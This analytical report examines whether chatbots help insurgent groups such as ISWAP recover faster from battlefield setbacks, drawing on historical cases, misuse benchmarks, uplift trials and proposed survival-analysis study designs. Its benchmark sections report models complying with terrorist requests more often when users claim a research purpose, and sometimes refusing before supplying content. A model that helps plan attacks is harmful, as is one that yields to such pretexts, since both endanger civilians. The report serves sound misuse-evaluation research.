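Groups may also decide against a change they know how to make. RAND concludes that the Tamil Tigers had the resources and skill to build truck bombs large enough to overcome the barriers around important buildings. They chose not to, perhaps because killing many civilians and foreigners would have damaged their support abroad. The IRA did build larger bombs, and the damage often fell on people whose support it wanted. An analyst who saw only that a group had stopped attacking a protected building might wrongly conclude that the group could not work out how to overcome the protection.

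Armed groups generally seem cautious about trying new methods until the old ones stop working, and many then fail to find a replacement. A chatbot is most useful to a group that already wants to change and has people who can carry out the change. Boko Haram probably fits that description better than most, so estimates based on its experience may overstate what a typical group would gain.

### How long responses have taken

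A new defence usually works for a while before a group finds a way around it. RAND calls this period the window of effectiveness, and it equals the adaptation lag when the setback is a new countermeasure. The two RAND studies describe many moves and countermoves but seldom date both. These are some of the examples that come closest to giving both dates, with the date of the Bali bombings added from the public record.

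| Group | First event | Later event | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional IRA | Attack with one mortar, November 1984 | Attack with nine mortars at Newry, 28 February 1985 | Three to four months |
| Jemaah Islamiyah | Almost half of 38 bombs fail, December 2000 | Bali bombings, October 2002 | About 22 months |
| Tamil Tigers | Navy buys faster boats, end of the 1990s | Discovery of an unfinished submarine, 2000 | Probably a year or two |

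None of these intervals is a true adaptation lag. The IRA's attack in November 1984 seems to have been a rehearsal for the Newry attack, which killed nine police officers. The interval between the two therefore covers only the last stage of preparation, after the group had spent years improving its mortars.

Jemaah Islamiyah made its bombs much more reliable after the failures of December 2000. It may have done this long before the Bali attack, which used a few bombs rather than dozens and killed 202 people. The 22 months between the attacks are therefore at best an upper limit on how long the improvement took.

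The Tamil Tigers' adaptation has no clear end date. Sri Lankan sources believed that the group wanted submarines because the navy's new boats were proving effective against its surface craft. The Tigers had thought of this response within a couple of years. An unfinished submarine was found in a shipyard in Phuket, Thailand, but RAND could not establish whether the group ever used one.

A group can respond to a countermeasure without defeating it, so better dates would not settle every question. When jamming disrupted its radio-controlled bombs, the IRA worked on new electronics and also returned to older ways of setting bombs off. If an older method worked again within a week, the lag to the first effective response was one week, even if the jammers kept blocking radio signals for another year. An analyst would need to record both the time to the first effective response and the time to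 defeat the jammers, because a chatbot might speed up the engineering without changing how quickly the group returned to an older method.

Countermeasures can also keep slowing a group after it has found a way to counter them. IRA members had to keep searching cars, buildings and weapons for listening and tracking devices. Brendan Hughes, a senior member, said the technology had almost brought the group to a standstill. People RAND interviewed thought the burden mattered most in Britain, where the IRA's cells were small and isolated. In Northern Ireland, the IRA had enough people to absorb the extra work.

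The arrival of AI is also hard to date. The Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan was the first to give its supporters guidance on AI, in a June 2025 magazine issue. But Broekaert and Clarke found that supporters had been experimenting with generative AI since about 2023, and in Nigeria the training of commanders had also begun by then. Jihadist groups often try a technology before they write about it. An analyst who relied on the magazine would date AI's arrival about two years late and wrongly count those years of fighting as part of the period before chatbots.

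## Tests of AI models and of people who use them

Researchers can test chatbots and, with more difficulty, the people who use them, though they cannot rerun a war without chatbots. A willingness test checks whether a model will answer a harmful request. A comparison with public sources checks whether the answer adds anything to what the user could have looked up. A trial with people checks whether those who have the model do better than those who don't.

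A model can help on one of these tests and not on another. For example, a chatbot might readily tell the road unit how to move food by river, and explain it better than any website, but the unit couldn't use the advice because it has no boats. Only a trial with people measures uplift itself, and researchers must time the participants to measure speed.

### Willingness to answer

Tech Against Terrorism, the nonprofit that tracks AI-assisted attacks, has also built a benchmark for terrorist misuse of AI. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) gives the first results, published in July. The researchers graded almost 2,500 answers from 27 models to questions based on real terrorist use cases. They asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up. In some prompts the user said they wanted to cause harm, in others they said they were doing research, and in the rest they gave no particular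 purpose.

The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of cases they refused at first but then supplied the content. According to DW, the German broadcaster, 32 per cent of all answers gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. If the outright refusals gave no such help, roughly three-quarters of the other answers did.

Models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, and with 42 per cent of the same requests when the user claimed to be doing research. They refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, autonomous operations and planning by AI agents. Those last three subjects are closer to the help Boko Haram's commanders described.

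The figures for individual models are less certain than the overall figures. If the 2,500 answers were spread evenly, each model gave about 92, so a rate of one in three would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The test can probably distinguish the most cautious models from the least cautious, but not models ranked next to each other.

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that by October the researchers had tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, and that three in five failed. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100. Open models with their safeguards removed did very badly, but *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence of extremist organisations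 using such models, apart from one chatbot.

The July figure is a share of answers and the October figure is a share of models, so the October result does not mean that models had become twice as helpful since July. Suppose a model fully answers one mass-casualty question in a hundred on average. In a test with 100 such questions, it has a 63 per cent chance of fully answering at least one, and so failing. That standard is sensible for deciding whether to release a model, since one full answer may be all an attacker needs, but it is a poor guide to how much help a typical user gets.

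### Comparison with public sources

The researchers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches to collect what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, then graded how much each answer added. By that standard, 15 of the 27 models in the July test gave at least one answer about explosives or CBRN weapons that went beyond public information.

This is a better baseline than assuming that anything online is easy to find. However, a commander who is bad at searching would find less than the agent did, and a group with a foreign trainer might already know more.

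Even an accurate grade is a poor measure of how much time an answer saves. If an answer saves the road unit six hours of searching, it shortens the unit's 62-day lag by 0.4 per cent. If it also stops the unit from trying a bad idea, it saves another 41 days. The answer would get the same grade in both cases, because nobody in the benchmark acts on it.

A unit adapting to failure also questions the model more than once. It tries something, sees part of it fail, and returns with a new account of what happened. A test that grades one reply to one question doesn't measure how the model handles that follow-up, whether the commander believes the answer, or whether his men can carry it out.

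### Military planning

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the stage at which a US military staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Recovering from a defeat starts with a similar step. For each of ten invented crises, the model received ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory, and wrote a brief. Another AI model graded the briefs against a total of 1,257 pass-or-fail items written by experts.

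The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. On average, the models included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those they had to infer. About six in ten of their failures were omissions. They were especially weak at identifying what the commander still needed to find out, meeting 31 per cent of those requirements.

That weakness could matter after a lost battle, when a chatbot has to ask about gaps in the commander's account. But Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs by human officers to compare against, so a commander working alone might leave out just as much.

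The benchmark also shows how one score can reflect both willingness and ability. A content filter cut off nine briefs by Claude Fable 5.1, and the researchers graded the fragments. When those nine briefs were excluded, the model scored about the same as Claude Opus 5.

The US Air Force compared planning software with people in a simulated battle in 2025. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tools' plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not typically cover such a scenario. The 97 per cent figure also covers only the best of several tools, so it favours the software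 more than an average would.

An earlier round the same year had a less dramatic result on quality. Henley (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Its accuracy was only on a par with theirs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Breaking Defense (2025) adds that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. An armed group may lack that expertise.

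For an insurgent group, the quality of the plans would matter far more than the minutes saved. Suppose the road unit's own ideas worked 48 per cent of the time, the software's worked 97 per cent of the time, and each failure took 41 days. On its own, the unit would lose an average of about 44 days to failed ideas. With the software, it would lose about one day. The percentages describe plans in a simulation, so they give no reason to expect such a large gap in a real war. Still, an experiment that timed only the planning would miss most of the effect.

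These studies test models alone or compare software with people. There seems to be no published randomised trial that compares military planners working with and without a language model, or that tests language models in after-action review, the formal discussion of what went wrong.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The biology trial mentioned earlier is a good model for such an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants worked independently on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks and could make as many attempts as they liked.

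Everyone had the same four hours of training in using language models before the draw, so only access to the models differed between the groups. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not pick the best-looking result afterwards.

The outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

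Very few people in either group finished, so the null result does not show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a fivefold gain seems very unlikely.

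People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. The six-day difference treats people who never succeeded as still trying when the study ended, so it partly reflects the higher success rate of the group with models (69 per cent against 55). There was no significant time saving on the other tasks.

People with models also made their first requests for materials sooner, but they were about as likely as people without them to ask for the wrong ones. An insurgent unit in the same position would start its next attempt earlier and fail about as often.

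The models are now several generations old. Most dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Repeating the study with current models could well show a larger effect. The participants were also beginners in a fully equipped laboratory, whereas Boko Haram's commanders had years of experience and had to find their own supplies.

Over the weeks, the people with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without models increasingly thought that models would have helped. People who have never used a tool may therefore be the most likely to exaggerate what it can do.

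### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Even experts doing familiar work can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI. The researchers expressed the effect as:

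S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, AI had increased their measured working time by 19 per cent.

Suppose a task would have taken a programmer 100 minutes without AI but took 119 minutes with it. If the programmer believed that AI had cut the time by 20 per cent, they would think the task would have taken 149 minutes without AI.

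The programmers probably had a fair idea of how long each task took. They reported their times after finishing each one, and Becker and colleagues also had screen recordings. But the programmers misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. Boko Haram's former fighters had to make the same judgement from memory.

The slowdown is out of date because it concerns tools from early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten of the original programmers completed tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI, and 47 new ones about 4 per cent faster. The uncertainty ranges of both estimates include no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, since many programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Those who used several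 AI agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

In a separate METR survey (2026), 349 technical workers gave median estimates that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A commander could produce three times as many plans without recovering from a defeat any sooner. METR staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

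Chat records show what people asked a model and when, but researchers still have to guess what those people would have done without it. METR (2026) had a language model read transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, and the researcher considers them an upper limit on the real gain.

Faster individuals do not always make a faster organisation. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents grew several times faster. In an armed group, a commander who can draft a plan in minutes may only give his superiors more plans to approve.

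### A safe experiment on recovery from defeat

Researchers could measure recovery directly by letting teams lose a harmless game. Suppose each team of four runs a delivery company in an invented city, competing with a computer-controlled rival. Each team plays until it has a plan that works well. The rival then changes its strategy without warning, and the plan stops working. The team has to find out why, revise its plan and start winning again.

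The game has no weapons or targets. Its rules are new, so neither the teams nor the model can look up the answer. Half the teams, chosen at random, get a language model in addition to the web search, game manual and notes that every team has. Another group could have a human adviser who knows the game well, similar to the foreign trainer in the road example.

The clock starts when the rival changes its strategy, even if the team does not notice for some time. A team has recovered once it earns at least 90 per cent of its earlier income for three rounds in a row, which makes it less likely that one lucky round will count as a recovery. The game's software records every move, and the players note when they agree on a cause and when they choose a new plan. These invented results show why the separate steps matter:

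| Average minutes spent on | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 12 | 12 |
| Agreeing on a cause | 15 | 8 |
| Choosing a new plan | 9 | 4 |
| Carrying it out | 10 | 10 |
| Recovering from failed plans | 14 | 22 |
| **Total** | **60** | **56** |

The teams with a model choose their first new plan 12 minutes sooner, but lose eight of those minutes because more of their plans fail. Players might well remember the quick answers and report saving much more than four minutes. The researchers should ask players to estimate the time saved before showing them the actual times, because the size of the error would help in judging other people's accounts.

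The earlier trials suggest some precautions. A pilot should establish that most teams can recover in the time available, or the experiment may produce as few successes as the biology trial. Teams should agree to play under either condition before they are assigned to one, and all should play the same game, so that nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI. Teams that never recover should stay in the results, since dropping them would make a model look better if its bad advice had ruined some teams.

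The experiment would need many teams to detect a small effect. If about two-thirds of teams take between half and twice the typical time, roughly 16 teams in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a model halves recovery time. Detecting a reduction of a quarter would require about 90 teams in each group, and detecting the four-minute saving in the table would require about 1,600. Researchers could use fewer teams if they gave each one several setbacks, although teams might get better at recovering with practice.

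Some variations would bring the game closer to an armed group's situation. A new plan might require vans that take 20 minutes to arrive, which would show how much of the model's advantage remains when a team has to wait for supplies. Another version could let only a central adviser use the model, so teams would have to send that person their questions, much as Boko Haram's fighters passed theirs to the AI units. The researchers could also let a second team read the first team's notes before facing the same setback, and time how quickly the solution spreads.

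### How far the results would transfer

Researchers could not use the minutes that students save in a game to calculate how many days a chatbot saves an insurgent group. The game would overstate the benefit because it gives teams prompt and accurate results, whereas a commander may hear late or false reports and pass them on to the chatbot. The experimental model would also answer every question about deliveries, while a commercial chatbot might refuse a question about an attack.

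The game would also understate the value of avoiding a failed plan, because a team that chooses badly loses only imaginary money and can try again within minutes.

Players' experience could raise or lower the gain from using a model. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more from a model because they can recognise its mistakes and ask better questions. But the programmers whom AI slowed down in early 2025 were experts too. Researchers could repeat the game with people who plan for a living, such as relief workers who manage supplies or officers in training. Keeping one older model in each new round would help them tell whether a larger gain came from better models or from different players.

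The share of time a model saves at each step may transfer better than the total. If students, relief workers and officers all found the cause and chose a response in half the time, armed groups with similar access might do the same. For the road unit, that would save five of its 62 days. The estimate would change a great deal if the model also changed the number of failed attempts, the part of the game that least resembles a war.

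## What would count as evidence of faster adaptation

Researchers could test the effect of chatbots in a real war by comparing how long units with and without a chatbot took to recover from many setbacks. There seems to be no published study of this kind. The attack counts usually cited do not measure how quickly a group recovers from failure.

### When the clock starts and stops

An episode could start with a repelled assault or a new countermeasure. In a repelled assault, a unit attacks a defended position and leaves without taking it. Timing starts on the day of the first failure against that defence, and later failures belong to the same episode. Otherwise, a unit that failed three times before succeeding would add two extra episodes, each shorter than the real one. For a new countermeasure, such as a trench, timing starts on the day it first affects the unit, even if the commander takes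 weeks to notice.

The episode ends with the first effective response, when the unit does something differently and achieves what the defence had prevented. A unit that repeats its old attack and succeeds because half the garrison is away has not adapted. One success can also be luck, so the researcher might require the new method to work in two of the next three attempts, and then date the response to the first success. Returning to an older method or copying another group's counts as a response, but switching to undefended villages does not, because the unit still has not overcome the defence.

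These rules are hard to apply to public records. The New Humanitarian's *Boko Haram Is Back, and Nigeria's IDP Return Policy Is in Trouble* includes a timeline of attacks in Borno state from January to October 2025, based on interviews with resettled displaced people and checked where possible against public reports. It lists six assaults as repulsed. *Unseen advances, quiet offensives* (Samuel, 2025) names 16 bases that ISWAP overran, at least briefly, in the first half of 2025. Those 16 include four of the six places where the timeline lists a repulsed assault.

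One of them is Sabon Gari, where a returning army patrol helped drive ISWAP off on 4 January. ISWAP attacked the base again on 9 March and 24 March, but the timeline gives no result for either attack, and Samuel does not date the base's fall. The lag was 64 days if ISWAP took the base with a new plan on 9 March, or 79 days if it did so on 24 March. But Samuel reports that an Islamic State editorial in January counted Sabon Gari among ISWAP's successes. If the editorial meant the 4 January attack, ISWAP did not consider it a failure, and there may be no lag to measure. ISWAP also uses feints, according to The New Humanitarian, and a feint can look like a repelled assault even when it has served its purpose.

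It is better to classify units by whether they had access to a chatbot when the setback happened. If a unit gets access halfway through an episode, the time before that date counts as time without AI. Counting only the units that asked a chatbot about the problem could bias the result. Suppose two units with the same access lose men in an ambush. One changes its route the next day without asking anybody. The other struggles for two months, then asks the chatbot and finds an answer. If only the second counts as an AI user, the chatbot will seem to have slowed it down.

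### Coding without knowledge of AI use

Coders must judge whether a unit really changed its method, and a coder who knows that the unit had a chatbot may be quicker to see an improvement. Medical researchers have measured this kind of bias. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review, cites a comparison of trials that measured the time until an event and relied on an assessor's judgement. It reports that assessors who knew which patients had received the treatment exaggerated its effect. An exaggeration of the same size could make a chatbot that made no difference appear to raise the rate of recovery by about 37 per cent, with a plausible range from 8 to 75 per cent.

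The review found no such bias on average when it pooled judgement-based outcomes with objective ones. Coders should therefore rely on plain facts where they can, such as whether the soldiers left the base.

Coders who don't know which units had AI can still be biased by a case file whose author knew. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives the example of a committee that judges a patient's case from a summary written by a researcher who knows which treatment the patient received. In the field study, one team should build the case files from attack and military records alone, while another works out which units had chatbots. The files should number the days from the setback and leave out calendar dates, since coders will assume that a unit fighting in 2025 had AI and one fighting in 2021 did not. After coding the files, the coders can guess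 which units had AI. If they do much better than chance, the precautions have failed.

### Units that never respond

As with the teams in the delivery game, units that never find an answer have to stay in the results. Suppose five units suffer the same setback. Three respond after two, three and four months, and the other two still have no answer after a year. The median lag is three months among the units that responded, but four months among all five. The researcher can calculate the four-month median without knowing how long the last two units will take.

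Dropping unfinished episodes would be especially misleading in a study of chatbots, because the episodes with AI are the most recent. Suppose the median lag is six months both before and after chatbots arrive, but the researcher can follow the recent setbacks for only four months. About 37 per cent of the recent episodes will have ended by then, and the median lag among those will be less than two months. Adaptation would appear more than three times as fast even though nothing had changed. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, avoids this error by counting each unfinished episode for as long as the researcher could observe it.

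Samuel reports that ISWAP has found no comprehensive answer to air strikes, although its fighters dig shallow bunkers in front of their homes. The bunkers may save lives, but they don't help a unit that is attacking a base when a jet arrives. A study of assaults would therefore have to record the air-strike episode as unfinished, even if the group was doing well against other defences.

Other episodes end because the army destroys the unit. A researcher who treats these episodes as unfinished assumes that the destroyed units would have responded at the same rate as the rest. That is doubtful, because slow learners are probably easier for the army to destroy. The researcher should therefore also report how many units the army destroyed among those with chatbots and among those without.

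### The hazard ratio and the size of the study

The hazard is the rate at which units that have not yet responded begin to do so. The hazard ratio divides the rate for units with a chatbot by the rate for units without one, so a ratio above 1 means that units with a chatbot respond sooner. If each rate stays constant over time, it equals:

hazard = ln 2 ÷ median lag

If units without a chatbot have a median lag of six months, their hazard is about 0.116 a month. If units with one have a median lag of four months, their hazard is about 0.173 a month, which is 1.5 times as high. Within six months, 50 of 100 units without a chatbot would respond, compared with about 65 of 100 units with one. Within a year, the numbers would be 75 and about 88.

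Medical researchers often use Schoenfeld's formula to work out how many events they need to detect a given ratio. *Association of antiretroviral regimen changes and tuberculosis preventive therapy with all-cause mortality*, a study of HIV patients in Ethiopia, applied it with the usual settings, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent significance level. With those settings it is:

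D = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ [p(1 − p) × (ln HR)²]

D is the number of completed adaptations, HR is the hazard ratio, and p is the share of episodes in units with a chatbot. With an even split, p is 0.5.

| Median lag without a chatbot | Median lag with a chatbot | Hazard ratio | Adaptations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | 1.2 | About 945 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.5 | About 191 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2.0 | About 66 |

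The study would need more episodes than adaptations, because some units won't respond before follow-up ends. If the ratio is 1.5 and the researcher follows each episode for a year, about 81 per cent will end in a response, so 191 adaptations would take about 235 episodes. The gap was much larger in the Ethiopian study, which needed only 46 deaths but, with about 15 per cent of patients expected to die, had a planned sample of 302 before allowing for missing records.

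An uneven split is one of several things that would raise the number of adaptations the study needs. If only one episode in ten involves a unit with a chatbot, it needs about 531. *Sodium channel-inhibiting drugs and cancer survival*, the plan for a study of medical records, allowed for 20 patients without the drugs for each patient taking them, and needed 1,344 deaths to detect a ratio of 1.42. An even split would have needed about 256. The plan also includes Schoenfeld's advice that the formula may be unreliable in studies that are not randomised if the two groups differ greatly in other ways, as units with and without chatbots probably do.

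Episodes within one unit also resemble each other, because the same commander and mechanics handle them all. The usual correction multiplies the required number of adaptations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of episodes per unit and r is the correlation between them. With ten episodes per unit and a correlation of 0.1, the study would need about 363 adaptations. This correction applies when each unit either has a chatbot throughout or never has one. Comparing the same units before and after they get access can require fewer adaptations.

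The hazard may not be constant either. If a response requires boats that take a month to obtain, nobody can respond in the first month, with or without a chatbot. The hazard ratio might also change during an episode, for example if a chatbot helps a lot with the easy problems that units solve early but hardly at all with those that take longer. *An approach to trial design and analysis* describes a test that allows for changing ratios and needs about 20 per cent more events than the standard one, which would raise the number of events required from 191 to about 230.

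At a rate of six repulsed assaults in ten months, Borno would take more than 26 years to produce 191, even if each one was a real setback and led to a response. Military files probably contain many more, but a study would still have to include smaller and more frequent setbacks, such as failed ambushes, or combine several wars. Combining wars makes it harder to find comparable units.

### What the Nigerian attack counts include

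The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) attributes 20 attacks in Nigeria to ISWAP in 2024 and 92 in 2025. Vision of Humanity, the institute's website, cited that increase in its article on the group's use of AI. A reader could easily conclude that chatbots had helped the group carry out more attacks.

Some of ISWAP's increase may come from better attribution, because the index relies on a database of incidents reported in open sources, and many of those attacks have no named perpetrator. Attacks attributed to ISWAP, to JAS (listed in the index as Boko Haram) or to Lakurawa, a newer group linked to the Islamic State, rose from 49 to 145. But the total for Nigeria rose only from 120 to 171, so all other attacks, including those attributed to nobody, fell from 71 to 26. At the extreme, that entire drop of 45 would reflect ISWAP attacks that were not attributed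 to the group in 2024. ISWAP's comparable figure for 2024 would then be 65, and its attacks would have risen by about 42 per cent instead of 360 per cent. The true increase is probably between the two. The Institute for Economics & Peace notes that the share of attacks attributed to a group also rose worldwide in 2025.

Samuel's figure of over 300 incidents in 2025 is not directly comparable with the lower count. According to his main text, it covers only January to March and includes both factions, with JAS responsible for most of the attacks. The Institute for Security Studies' *Boko Haram's Cameroonian commanders are extending the group's reach* counts only attacks carried out under the group's Cameroonian leaders, 714 of them in 2025.

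| Source | Period | What it counts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Economics & Peace | All of 2025 | ISWAP in Nigeria | 92 |
| Institute for Economics & Peace | All of 2025 | JAS in Nigeria | 43 |
| Samuel | January to March 2025 | Both factions in Nigeria | Over 300 |
| Institute for Security Studies | All of 2025 | Both factions, under Cameroonian commanders | 714 |

For the two factions in Nigeria, Samuel's figure works out to about 100 attacks a month and the index's to about 11. The gap in deaths is smaller: Samuel's figure is over 500 in three months, and the index's is 597 for the whole year. The attacks missing from the index are therefore probably mostly small, like the robberies and kidnappings that make up much of The New Humanitarian's timeline. Samuel thinks even his casualty figures may be too low, because many attacks in areas the factions control go undocumented.

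National totals can also miss a group that moves to another country. The Institute for Security Studies reports that army offensives and air strikes in Nigeria have driven fighters towards the Cameroonian border. If a unit under pressure in Borno starts raiding villages in Cameroon, Nigeria's total falls even though the unit has neither given up nor overcome the air strikes.

None of these counts measures the adaptation lag. A robbery on a farm road, for example, does not show whether JAS has recovered from a failed assault. An analyst could still use any of them to study violence in the region, as long as the same rules applied in both years.

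### What else changed in Nigeria

Foreign instructors are the most problematic alternative explanation because they may account for the same change that a fighter credited to AI. Former combatants told Samuel that at least seven Islamic State instructors had been in the region since 2024. According to Samuel, ISWAP used to attack in large groups that chanted and fired from a distance, which warned the defenders and led to heavy losses. The group now prefers night attacks by smaller units, which Samuel says the Islamic State taught it to coordinate.

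Samuel describes forces of three units, each with about 60 men, in which only one unit starts the attack. The total of about 180 men is close to the 200 in the fighter's story. A man in such a force could truthfully say that the group had learned not to send everybody at once, even if the idea came from an instructor.

ISWAP also began attacking with armed drones in 2024, after a couple of years of trials. Drones can't directly explain most of the extra attacks. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) cites a count of only 16 ISWAP drone incidents since 2014, ten of them attacks. Drones may have helped more by showing commanders where the soldiers were, and those flights could easily go unrecorded.

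The group's circumstances had improved in other ways. It had captured the Sambisa forest in 2021 and reorganised its provinces, which put more targets within reach. ISWAP and JAS had fought each other heavily since 2022, and when they stopped in late 2024, both had more men for attacks on the state. Fewer of their members were deserting. Niger's withdrawal from the regional military force weakened joint operations. The Borno government had also moved more than 170,000 displaced people back to their home areas over the past few years, many to places where JAS could rob or kidnap them.

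The timing also weakens the case that chatbots caused the rise in ISWAP's attacks. The AI use in Juelich's study dates mostly from 2023 and 2024, according to AFP's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, but the index recorded relatively few ISWAP attacks in 2024, even though the training had started. Perhaps the benefits took a year to appear, or the fighting with JAS hid them. JAS also had AI training, but its attacks in the index rose only from 26 to 43, so access to chatbots does not explain why ISWAP's rose so much more. AI may still have contributed to both increases.

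### Designs for a field study

Training in Nigeria took place in several sessions over two years, so some units probably got chatbots before others. A researcher could compare how the two groups' lags changed. Suppose the units trained early cut their median lag from eight months to five, while units still waiting for training cut theirs from seven to six over the same period. The early units improved by three months and the others by one, so the training's estimated effect is a two-month reduction in lag.

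This design assumes that the two sets of units would otherwise have improved equally. Leaders may have sent their best commanders to training first, and those commanders' units may already have been getting faster. Lags from before the training would help show whether they were. To separate the effect of the chatbots from that of the trainers' own advice, the researcher would need units that had the same trainers but no chatbots. The AI units can also pass a chatbot's answer to an untrained commander, which would make his unit a poor comparison.

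If chatbots speed up adaptation, units should adapt more slowly after a company closes their accounts. This test is most convincing when the timing has nothing to do with the fighting, such as when the company introduces a new detection method and closes many accounts on the same day. It is much weaker when the company acts on a tip from an army that is about to attack. A phone network failure is a poor substitute because it also cuts off messages, maps and calls to other commanders. The loss of access also has to last, since a gap of three days would hardly affect an adaptation lag of several months. HSToday reports that fighters moved to other accounts when a platform blocked one.

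Captured phones and laptops can show what commanders asked a chatbot and when, but the captured units may not resemble the others, since the army tends to capture devices from units it has just beaten. The devices also don't record what a trainer told a commander in person, so the chatbot may appear to be his only adviser.

Company logs would cover many more conversations than captured devices would. But the insurgents a company catches may be less careful and less skilled than those it misses, and it has no record of conversations with models that people run on their own computers. The logs would also have to be matched to military records, and wrong matches between accounts and units would make any real difference harder to detect.

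Interviews are the easiest of these to arrange, and a few changes could make them much more useful for measuring speed. The researcher could start from a list of repelled assaults and look for former fighters from each one, whether or not they knew anything about AI. The fighters would recount events in order, dating them by festivals, harvests and well-known battles, and the interviewer would ask about chatbots only at the end. The researcher would then check the dates against attack records. Errors of a few weeks would matter little if they were similar for units with and without AI.

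The most practical study would probably combine the training dates with this kind of interview. Account closures could provide stronger evidence, but the companies would have to cooperate, and few closures might have lasted long enough.

### From use to faster adaptation

The evidence for an effect can be put in order of strength:

1. The group used a chatbot. Interviews, logs or captured devices can establish this.
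2. A particular piece of advice led to a particular change. The advice has to come before the decision and contain something the commander did not already have in mind.
3. The change came sooner than in similar units without a chatbot.
4. Units with a chatbot also got better results, such as taking more of the bases they attacked or losing fewer men for each one.
5. Other researchers found the same thing in another group or another war.

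For Boko Haram, the first step is well supported. The trench story only partly supports the second, because the idea came from a film. Nothing published so far supports the third.

A unit can adapt sooner and still get no better results because the army is adapting too. This is one possible reason for the flat detonation rate Trebbi and colleagues found in Afghanistan. A lack of better results at the fourth step would therefore not invalidate a convincing finding at the third.

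### Results that would count against an effect

Before they see the data, the researchers should write down what results would change their minds. A hazard ratio close to 1 would count against faster adaptation, but how strongly depends on its margin of error. With 191 adaptations and an estimate of exactly 1, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.75 to 1.33. That would be good evidence against a fall in the median lag from six months to four, but not against a fall from six to five. To rule out an increase of more than 15 per cent in the rate of response, the study would need nearly 800 adaptations.

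Even if units with chatbots adapted faster, some patterns would count against the chatbots being the cause. The units' lags might have started to shorten well before they got access, or units with the same instructors but no chatbot might have improved just as much. Units with chatbots might also have saved as much time waiting for spare parts as they did thinking of new plans, which would suggest that something else, such as more money, was speeding them up.

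Dates in captured records could undermine individual claims that a chatbot sped up a change. If a commander ordered the change on Monday and asked the chatbot about it on Wednesday, the answer may have reassured him, but it did not speed up his decision. If units kept adapting at the same pace for months after losing their accounts, chatbots were probably making little difference by then, although the units could have kept what they had already learned.

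The study should also be able to detect whether chatbots slow units down, either because the answers are wrong or because units have to wait for an AI unit to reply.

### Access, privacy and publication

The people who hold the best records have reasons to withhold them. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* says it is often hard to know how attackers used AI because security agencies do not release the information. The article also quotes an expert who told the UK parliament that court filings and forensic reports increasingly document chat logs. A researcher could use those records to practise the coding, but few of them concern insurgent units.

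An AI company may hope for a small effect, while a defence ministry may prefer a large one because it is easier to blame a chatbot than to admit that a garrison was badly supplied. Both should agree to publication before anyone knows the result. They should be able to remove dangerous details but not to block the main estimate.

Searching chat logs for fighters also means reading other people's messages. Someone in Maiduguri who asks about trenches may be a farmer or a journalist. To protect these users, company staff could match users to units themselves and give the researcher only the unit's code, the date of access and the dates of relevant questions. The researcher would then have to trust the company's matching, so an outside auditor should check a sample.

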